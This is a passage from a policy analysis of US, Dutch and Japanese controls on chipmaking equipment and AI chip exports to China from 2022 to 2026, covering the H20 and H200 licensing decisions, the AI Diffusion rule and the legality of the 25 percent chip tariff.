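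SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of its chips that work, but the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded from press reports and company documents that SMIC made 7-nanometre chips at "significantly reduced efficiency and yield". ASML told the committee that its best immersion machines could reach 3 to 5 nanometres only with advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield would probably be too low to justify the cost. That last point is a commercial judgement, and a government that badly wants AI chips may be willing to lose money on them. The need for deposition and etching equipment also means that American companies supply tools China needs to get around its lack of EUV, even though they do not make lithography machines for advanced chips.

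### The Netherlands and Japan follow in 2023

In October 2022 the United States cut off China's advanced factories from American tools, but it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop sales of immersion lithography machines. Both issued rules in mid-2023. Japan's rules covered 23 kinds of equipment, from cleaning to lithography. The Dutch rule restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, and their sales to China ended after a transition period.

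ASML's older NXT:1970i and 1980i can also make 7-nanometre chips, but factories worldwide use them for ordinary 28-nanometre ones. The Dutch left both models out of their export controls. BIS's October 2023 equipment rule, issued the same day as its new chip limits, claimed authority over them under the de minimis rule, with a threshold of zero, but only for sales to China's advanced factories. The equipment rule also added more tools to the control list and extended the restrictions to Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024, and sales to factories that officially made older chips continued.

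By 2025 the three governments agreed on a core of more than three dozen tools that only advanced factories need. These fall under countrywide controls, which forbid sending a tool anywhere in China. The governments differed on nearly everything else, as McGuire's comparison makes clear:

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that only advanced factories need | Banned countrywide | Banned countrywide |
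| All other tools, when sold to advanced factories | Banned | Banned only in part |
| Servicing machines at advanced factories | Banned | Largely allowed |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Banned for most toolmakers | Allowed, except special parts for tools banned countrywide |

### The package of 2 December 2024

The Biden administration issued its last major equipment controls seven weeks before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted 24 more types of equipment and three types of software, added 140 names to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries. Most of the new names were Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and the investment companies backing them.

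BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules. One is based on destination and covers the tools under countrywide control. The other is based on the customer and covers a much wider range of tools, but only for certain listed firms that make or might make advanced chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts nine newly listed firms and seven older entries.

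Both rules reach a foreign machine if it contains a single chip made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security had found American tools so widespread in chip factories that it told exporters to presume any chip qualified. Every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, so the rules could in principle cover all such machines. McGuire said the administration acted after learning that foreign subsidiaries of American and allied companies were selling to listed factories that their parents could not supply.

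But BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, reasoning that their governments belonged to the international export control groups and could restrict the tools themselves. The new rules therefore applied to tools from places such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep shipping from home under their own governments' looser rules. A Dutch or Japanese company shipping to China from Malaysia needed an American licence only for the tools under countrywide control, plus one further category of tools if the customer was one of the 16 listed firms. BIS also promised case-by-case review, instead of likely denial, wherever an uncontrolled foreign tool could do the same job.

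The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time, because Chinese AI chips relied on imports. BIS set the limit at a memory bandwidth density of 2:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A stack that delivers 819 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production was over the limit. It used density, as it had for processors, to stop buyers from switching to a larger number of smaller stacks. Licence applications for Chinese companies faced a presumption of denial, while foreign companies with factories in China could expect approval. The control did not cover HBM that a manufacturer had already joined to a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory attached. Suppliers had until 31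 December 2024 to comply, which gave Chinese buyers four weeks to stock up.

For ordinary DRAM, BIS dropped the 18-nanometre test, which ChangXin Memory Technologies had reportedly used calculations to get around. Memory makers could store much more data in the same space by redesigning the cell or stacking chips, without shrinking the dimension that BIS measured. The new test counted a chip as advanced if its memory cells were each smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the chip stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS has since changed these limits to 0.0026 and 0.20, which brings more chips under control, and added a third criterion based on the number of vertical connections used for stacking.

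Enforcing a ban on particular factories takes a lot of investigation, and the package included eight new warning signs for exporters. One was a customer whose managers or lead engineers also worked for a listed firm. Another was an order from a factory for older chips whose building was connected to a factory for advanced ones, since wafers could pass between them. BIS also created a licence exception that let one listed company buy equipment for older chips. The seller had to notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the company was not using the machines for advanced chips.

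### The $38 billion and how the committee counted it

China bought more chipmaking equipment than ever as the controls tightened. The committee found that the five leading toolmakers took in $38 billion from China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. China accounted for 44 percent of revenue at Tokyo Electron and 36 percent each at ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

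The committee asked the companies for their figures and assumed they were accurate. The total includes revenue from services such as maintenance, as well as from new machines. The committee used each company's financial year, except for one that supplied calendar-year figures, so the periods do not match exactly. It converted euros at $1.14, although the euro averaged about $1.08 in 2024, which added roughly $600 million to ASML's part. Its charts describe the sales as going to chip factories in China, which would include those that South Korean companies own there. The $38 billion total is therefore approximate, though none of this changes its scale, and most of the sales were legal.

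The toolmakers told the committee that part of the increase came from Chinese orders waiting since 2021 and 2022, which they shipped in 2023 because customers elsewhere had cut their spending. That fits the timing but does not explain which machines China wanted. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold worldwide rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. McGuire put the 2024 number at 90 machines, against 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newly banned models fell to zero. Chinese buyers had moved to the best machine they could still get, and they had reason to want many because multiple exposure takes so much machine time.

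### Where the controls leak

A factory that officially makes 28-nanometre chips can buy an NXT:1980i. Once the machine is in China, its owner can use it for finer chips or pass it to another factory. McGuire named new SMIC factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that the company describes as 28-nanometre sites, and said that evidence, which he did not publish, pointed to work on much finer chips. The committee wrote that Chinese companies "could be diverting" the machines, but did not document a case.

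The committee had better evidence that sales moved from one customer to another when BIS listed a company. Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all companies under restrictions by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Some of the new customers, such as SwaySure and Pengxinxu, had links to Huawei, and BIS did not list them until December 2024. The committee did not accuse Lam of breaking any law. It also counted as "restricted" some firms that appear only on a Pentagon list of military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment, and neither list bans equipment sales.

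BIS approved some sales to listed companies as well. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and another applied for 66 over nearly the same period. BIS approved 149 of the 262 applications, denied 27, and either returned the rest or had not yet decided on them. The committee thought the approvals were very likely for equipment that makes older chips.

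Toolmakers outside the United States had more freedom. The three American toolmakers' sales to companies under restrictions at the time fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. SMIC South, which runs China's largest 7-nanometre production line, could not get American equipment but still received some tools from allied countries.

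China could also still get the machines repaired. McGuire said that allied engineers worked on site at SMIC and Huawei factories, and that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. If he is right, a ban on servicing would affect machines that China already owns, which a ban on sales cannot do. He proposed using an existing rule that forbids servicing goods exported in violation of the regulations. BIS would declare that advanced Chinese factories had probably obtained some of their equipment illegally, and would then require a licence to service any equipment in those factories.

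The last gap concerns parts. Toolmakers often buy half or more of a machine's parts from other companies, and the United States and Japan are the largest suppliers. BIS has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, but they can often replace American parts with Japanese ones. American lawmakers also worried that Chinese engineers would reverse-engineer imported parts, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki.

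### Countrywide or factory by factory

The committee and McGuire both concluded that the United States should stop trying to distinguish between Chinese factories. A customs officer can check where a machine is going far more easily than what its owner will do with it. They proposed a countrywide ban on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers. All advanced chips are made on wafers of this size, and a company cannot redesign a tool to avoid the limit, as it can with a finer technical threshold. They also wanted countrywide control of the tools that BIS so far restricts only for particular factories, including the NXT:1980i.

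McGuire would suspend the exemptions for all 33 countries and restore them for any government that matched the American rules, much as the United States did with its 2022 controls on Russia. The Star's *Close the loopholes* (2025) reports that at the same hearing Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said both diplomacy and the foreign direct product rule "should be on the table". Congress has since taken up the countrywide approach in the MATCH Act.

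The proposal goes far beyond AI chips. Factories also use 300-millimetre wafers for many of the older chips in cars and household appliances. McGuire wanted to slow that production too, because forecasters expected China's share to rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027. BIS had designed its controls to leave this trade alone, and a ban would be hard to describe as a "small yard". The committee recognised a risk to supplies of ordinary chips and suggested letting engineers keep servicing some of the older factories.

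McGuire's evidence that American rules can work abroad is also weaker than he suggested. He told Congress that American toolmakers had reduced their sales to restricted factories in the three months after the December 2024 rules, and took this as a sign that the foreign direct product rule was effective. The passage he cited is about ASML and Tokyo Electron, which are exempt from that rule for most of what they sell. The committee could not tell whether their sales had fallen permanently or had only been delayed until later in the year.

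Equipment makers have two main objections. The first is that sales to China fund a large part of their research, so losing those sales would slow the companies whose lead the controls are meant to protect. The committee responded by quoting the companies' own executives. In November 2022 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else" after perhaps a temporary hiccup. KLA's chief executive had said much the same a month earlier. But China provided about 25 percent of the five companies' revenue at the time, compared with 39 percent in 2024, and a larger loss would take longer to make up. The committee accepted that there would be "short-term pain" and wanted all the companies to share it.

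The other objection is that foreign competitors will take the business. This has happened to some extent, but the committee's figures exaggerate it. Most of the increase at ASML was in lithography, where American companies do not compete. Tokyo Electron does compete with them, so its gains are the real evidence for the objection. The objection is an argument against the United States acting alone, and the committee used it to press for allied controls.

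Chinese competitors are a harder problem, because no agreement with allies would stop them. A ban would give them customers who now prefer foreign machines. The committee replied that China was already spending as much on its toolmakers as they could absorb, including money from a state fund that has raised about $100 billion for the whole chip industry in three rounds since 2014. It also argued that partial controls help Chinese toolmakers most, because they can copy the few banned tools one at a time and perfect them in factories where everything else is foreign and works well. A full ban would force them to replace everything at once, with fewer working factories to learn in. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and it depends on the allies joining the ban.

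### China's own machines

In 2015 a Chinese government advisory committee set targets for domestic immersion lithography by 2025 and EUV by 2030. China reached the first about a year late. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that the country began producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use in July 2026. *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) called this a potential turning point. Eight months earlier, McGuire had estimated that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably manage 90-nanometre chips, a level the industry reached in 2004.

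James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese production at only five machines a year, against 130 at ASML. At that rate, China would need 18 years to build as many immersion machines as it bought from ASML in 2024. A new machine must also run day and night and keep a chip's layers aligned, which a factory can confirm only by using it. SMIC had been testing a prototype from Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier, since at least 2025. SiCarrier's other subsidiaries work on etching equipment, optics and chemicals, and in 2025 it was raising $2.8 billion for a 25% stake in one of them.

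EUV is much further off. China has a prototype machine, but James found that it had not yet made any chips, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was also sceptical of Chinese claims that October. The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of the light source alone and said that 90 percent of it was Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have sources of 250 watts or more. Resist needs a fixed amount of light, so, all else equal, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer as a 250-watt source.

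## 2025: worldwide limits dropped, the H20 banned and released

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration moved to control where in the world AI chips went. Chinese companies that could not import the chips could still buy them through shell companies abroad or rent time on them in foreign data centres. The October 2023 rule had partly addressed this by requiring licences for exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and Washington used those licences to bargain. The Emirati technology company G42 got Nvidia chips only after it had sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and taken on Microsoft as a partner. Winter-Levy (2025) writes in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* that the deal took months and frustrated most of the people involved. Officials wanted a standard procedure instead of negotiating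 each deal separately.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The result was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS released on 13 January 2025. It divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Essentially unrestricted |
| Middle | About 150 countries, including India, Israel, Mexico, Poland and the UAE | A national cap through 2027 |
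| Third | China, Russia and the 20 other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS capped each middle-group country's chip imports at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap came to 50,000 H100s, or about three clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A government could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

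Companies could also qualify as trusted operators, whose chips did not count towards the cap either. Operators based in the first group could build data centres in most of the world without needing a licence for each one. American cloud companies had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside the first group and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. A company with a million chips could therefore put up to 70,000 of them in India, more than India's whole ordinary allowance.

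Companies from the middle group could apply for a similar status in one country at a time. They had to meet cybersecurity standards, vet their staff and suppliers, and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights. BIS hoped the prospect of more chips would persuade them to accept these conditions. If a country's companies refused, the cap would limit how many chips could leak through it to China.

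The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, though only for closed models above a threshold that no existing model had reached. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

### Who objected, and why

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hardest against the rule. Nvidia called it "a 200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and said it would weaken American companies without making the country safer. Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also warned that if Washington made American chips difficult to buy, most of the world would turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that the caps would create a worldwide shortage of computing power.

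Biden officials had considered the danger of Chinese competition for a year and found little sign of it. Winter-Levy reports that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and that China was still smuggling in Western chips to meet its own needs. A country that refused American conditions in early 2025 therefore had no comparable supplier. The officials' argument would hold only until China could make enough chips to export.

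Allied governments complained that the rule split the European Union, putting ten members in the first group and 17 in the middle one, although goods are supposed to move freely between them. A chip shipped from Berlin to Warsaw would count against Poland's cap. Virkkunen and Šefčovič said in a *Joint Statement* for the European Commission that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The middle group also included 19 of NATO's 32 members, so Washington was asking most of its formal military allies to accept limits meant to stop chips from being diverted to China.

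The rule had supporters in both parties. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The House Select Committee on the CCP had urged the administration to issue the rule.

### What BIS put in its place

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but gave no date for either.

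In the meantime, BIS issued three pieces of guidance. One advised American companies on how to recognise attempts to divert chips, and another warned of the consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. The third was about Huawei's Ascend chips, which BIS believed Huawei had developed in violation of American controls. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS stated in this guidance that using the chips anywhere in the world would break American law. In its press release, BIS described the guidance more mildly, as alerting industry to "the risks" of using Chinese chips.

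Guidance cannot cap the number of chips a country imports. The earlier rules remained in effect, so sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world still needed a licence (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025), but a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy as many chips as it liked. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not extend the licence requirement to those two countries, or to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, until November 2026. The administration had promised a replacement 18 months earlier.

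### The H20 ban of April 2025

The administration tightened the rules for China while it was preparing to loosen them for the rest of the world. On 9 April it told Nvidia that the H20, which the company had designed to fall just below the 2023 limits, now needed a licence. Nvidia said in a filing to investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

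The government gave the details to the companies instead of publishing a new threshold, so the numbers came out through the press. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) repeated a *Financial Times* report of what Intel had told its Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it reached any one of three limits:

| Speed, in gigabytes per second | Reported limit | H20 |
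|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Links and other input and output | 1,100 | 900 (links to other chips) |
| Both together | 1,700 | 4,900 |

The H20's computing power still met the 2023 rule, but its memory was nearly three times as fast as the new limit allowed. This fits awkwardly with the stated reason, since a chip's usefulness in a supercomputer depends largely on the speed of its links, and the H20's links were within their own limit. The new criteria make more sense as a way to limit running AI models, which the 2023 rule had not restricted.

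The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia first estimated that unsold H20s and commitments to suppliers would cost it $5.5 billion, but eventually reported a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It had designed the H20 mainly for China and could not easily sell it elsewhere. In the quarter when the ban took effect, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the ban and could not ship another $2.5 billion, but its total revenue still rose 69 percent from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

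Nvidia began to design around the new limits within weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company announced in May that it would modify the H20 again and develop another chip, the B30, which used ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory and could be linked in large numbers.

### The release, and the 15 percent

By then China had found bargaining power in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that industry uses in small amounts. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, and in April 2025, after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, it began to require licences to export seven of them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), the shortages threatened to stop factories in the United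 States and Europe.

The United States responded by telling makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. In July, BIS withdrew that requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. The same month, the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20.

In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and the MI308 on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. That share would have been $690 million on the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter before the ban. The arrangement immediately raised legal questions and gave the government a financial interest in sales it had blocked four months earlier as a security risk.

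Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20 and, in the Congressional Research Service's words, "effectively blacklisted" the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. In September, China's competition regulator said Nvidia had broken the conditions of its 2020 takeover of Mellanox. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s from August to October.

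The Congressional Research Service suggested that Beijing was holding out for more concessions. China was reportedly asking Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, and could use its complaints about the H20 to press for the B30. But the Chinese government also wants customers for Huawei, and has a record of closing its market to foreign companies once domestic ones can compete. Refusing the H20 served both aims, so it is unclear from the refusal alone which mattered more.

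### The 50 percent rule and the rare-earth truce

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. A subsidiary 60 percent owned by a listed company now needed the same licences as its parent. BIS added listed companies' shares together, so the rule also covered a company in which two of them held 30 and 25 percent.

The rule made exporters responsible for tracing ownership, which is hard in China. A listed company could also avoid the rule by reducing its stake in a subsidiary to 49 percent, and the rule would not have covered Honor, which Huawei had sold outright. But BIS would no longer have needed to identify each new subsidiary itself.

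On 9 October China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. They covered five more metals, equipment and technology for processing rare earths, and some battery materials. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) also lists industrial diamonds. China also claimed authority over goods made abroad with its rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made using American technology. It set the threshold at 0.1 percent of a product's value, while the American de minimis threshold is usually 25 percent. Controls this detailed must have taken longer than nine days to draft, so the 50 percent rule probably affected their timing more than their content.

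Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed on a truce. Trump lowered tariffs, and Xi agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume buying American soybeans and pause the October controls. The United States suspended the 50 percent rule, which was less than two months old, for a year from 10 November. China kept its April licensing system for the first seven rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and the United States kept its main controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

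### Security controls as bargaining counters

The Biden administration justified the controls in 2022 on military grounds, and former officials have said, publicly or to the Congressional Research Service, that past American governments refused to negotiate over such measures with China. The handling of the H20 in 2025 shows how far that approach had changed. The government banned the chip in April because it might end up in a supercomputer, then released it in July although neither the chip nor that risk had changed.

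Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the H20 restriction had been a bargaining chip in that year's trade talks with China, in which each side had things the other wanted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the release as part of the agreement on magnets. He also argued that it would do the United States little harm, because Nvidia had several better chips and selling an inferior one would keep Chinese developers using American technology.

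Their case is strongest on the magnets. American factories needed them immediately and could not get enough elsewhere, and the concessions restored the supply. The administration also gave up only restrictions it had recently introduced. The October 2022 and 2023 limits stayed in place, and it continued to add Chinese companies to the Entity List until that autumn, including 42 in March and 23 in September.

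Critics, including former officials and members of Congress, objected to trading national security decisions for commercial concessions or revenue. If the United States is willing to trade away its controls, China has a reason to look for leverage, and the events of 2025 support the critics on this point. China restricted rare earths in April and regained access to chip design software and the H20 in July. It announced much wider restrictions in October, and a month later the United States suspended the 50 percent rule.

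Negotiations also affected controls that no agreement mentioned. BIS reportedly held back measures against China during the tariff talks, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the long pause in Entity List additions began in October 2025. Nobody outside the government knows how many listings BIS would otherwise have made.

### When the suspension ran out

Both sides extended the suspension of their controls beyond November 2026. Bessent had announced in September that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the 50 percent rule to that date, and on 9 November China did the same for its October 2025 controls. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China had also extended its suspension of rules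 barring 16 American organisations from receiving goods with military uses. China's separate suspension of restrictions on minerals used in chipmaking, such as gallium and germanium, now lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

A week after the extension, the Commerce Department tightened other controls by releasing its rule on chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The rule also restricts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said that the National Security Council had written it with Bessent's Treasury Department, which had negotiated the truce. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" but did not end the truce.

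Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule's release and left their disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main question was now what each side would want in return for extending the truce beyond January, and that they might negotiate up to the deadline.

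## 2026: case-by-case licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025, four weeks after the truce with China took effect, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out that he did not specify what the 25 percent would be a share of. AMD, Intel and other companies could have the same terms. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the offer also covered AMD's MI325X.

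The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that also includes the H100 and the H20. It combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. Trump's offer left out Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, but the H200 was still a much bigger concession than the H20, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. American companies were using the H200 themselves. It has nearly seven times the H20's computing power and more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022.

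### The new limits

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip is below two limits:

- total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000;
- memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The second limit applies to all traffic between the processor and its memory, whether high-bandwidth memory or the cheaper graphics memory that Nvidia had planned to use in the B30. BIS set no limit on links between chips, so the H200 keeps its full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second.

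Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and a B200, the standard Blackwell chip, at about 2,250 trillion:

H200: TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

B200: TPP = 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

The H200's TPP is a quarter below the limit, while the B200's is 71 percent above it. The B200's memory also exceeds the permitted speed.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Review for China |
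|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

AMD's MI325X falls below the TPP limit by less than half a percent. BIS evidently chose the limit to fit that chip, which left the H200 well below it.

The rule also changed the aim of the controls. In 2022 Sullivan had wanted as large a lead as possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security now wrote that its conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply, a goal that even a narrow lead would meet. Jeffrey Kessler said in a bureau press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", which is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

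### What an exporter has to certify

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that it meets a list of conditions, including a cap on volume. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers received for use in the United States between the model's launch and the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. The cap rises only when Americans buy more of the same model, so it will level off as they move to newer chips.

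The cap also works against Nvidia's strategy since 2022 of designing chips only for China. Because the cap is half of a chip's American sales, a chip with no American sales cannot be sold to China under the policy. BIS further limited the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fall just under 21,000 and sell it to China on these terms.

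The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American customers. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so a new batch of H200s could take capacity from Blackwell. Nvidia can meet this condition most easily by selling chips already in stock.

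An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves the country. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It picks its own sample of chips and checks their computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. This would catch a chip more powerful than its datasheet claims, but it does not show who will use the chip.

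The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no listed company is involved or will have remote access to them. It must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must name any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran or five other countries.

Buyers that rent out the chips also may not transfer the weights of a model trained on them to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Chinese developers often release their weights publicly, and the rule does not explain how the condition applies to such releases.

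In effect, exporters must certify whether a customer is civilian or military, which BIS said in 2022 they could no longer determine. They have more information than before, but much of it comes from the buyer. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, but it cannot inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. As the law firm Covington (2026) notes, BIS still presumes denial for the same chips shipped to China from another country. It also presumes denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, therefore faces a stricter standard when it seeks H200s for a data centre in Malaysia than for one in Beijing.

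### How the 25 percent became a tariff

The testing requirement sends H200s through the United States, though chips going from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China have no commercial reason to stop there. Nvidia imports the chips and pays a 25 percent tariff on their value. After the laboratory tests them, Nvidia ships them to China under its licence. The Congressional Research Service cited press reports that the review was widely accepted to be a way of collecting the tariff.

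Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 in Proclamation 11,002. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the tariff has the same performance thresholds as the export rule. But the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary may add more exemptions. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether any chip meant for use in the United States would be subject to the tariff.

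The tariff also settled that the 25 percent applies to the value of the chips when they enter the United States, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. If the two were the same, $1 billion of H200s would bring in $250 million, compared with $150 million under the 15 percent arrangement for the H20.

### Whether the arrangement is legal

The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging fees. In February 2026 it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency powers law did not authorise the President to impose tariffs, but it described Section 232 as a statute that does. The dispute is therefore over whether this particular tariff adjusts imports.

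The Commerce Department had found that the United States makes too few chips and depends on foreign ones. A tariff on chips that enter the country only for laboratory testing and then leave does little about that. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a court might see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports. Defenders can reply that some chips for domestic use might still be subject to the tariff, and that a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. They can also point out that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision has put that in doubt.

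A second problem is the Export Control Reform Act's ban on fees charged "in connection with" licence applications. The administration charged the fee under a separate trade law instead, but the ban may be broad enough to cover a charge under any law if its purpose is to sell access to a licence. No court appears to have interpreted the ban, so the outcome is hard to predict.

The constitutional objection is harder to avoid, because Congress cannot remove it by changing a statute. The Supreme Court has applied the Export Clause, which bans taxes on exports, even to charges that do not fall on the goods themselves, such as taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports. But it has allowed general taxes that also affect exporters, including a tax on the whole net income of a company whose main business was exporting.

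The administration's best argument is that it collects the tariff when the chips arrive, and that the tariff does not cover exactly the chips that are exported. For example, a chip made in the United States and exported to China would not be taxed. But the chips enter the United States only because BIS requires it before they can go to China. If nearly every domestic buyer is exempt, the tariff falls on chips because someone intends to export them, which is the test the Court has used.

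The government may charge exporters for services, but the charge has to match how much they use them. A fee for testing would plausibly depend on the number of chips tested, but the tariff rises with the price of the chips. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the administration had defended the tariff as a fee for services.

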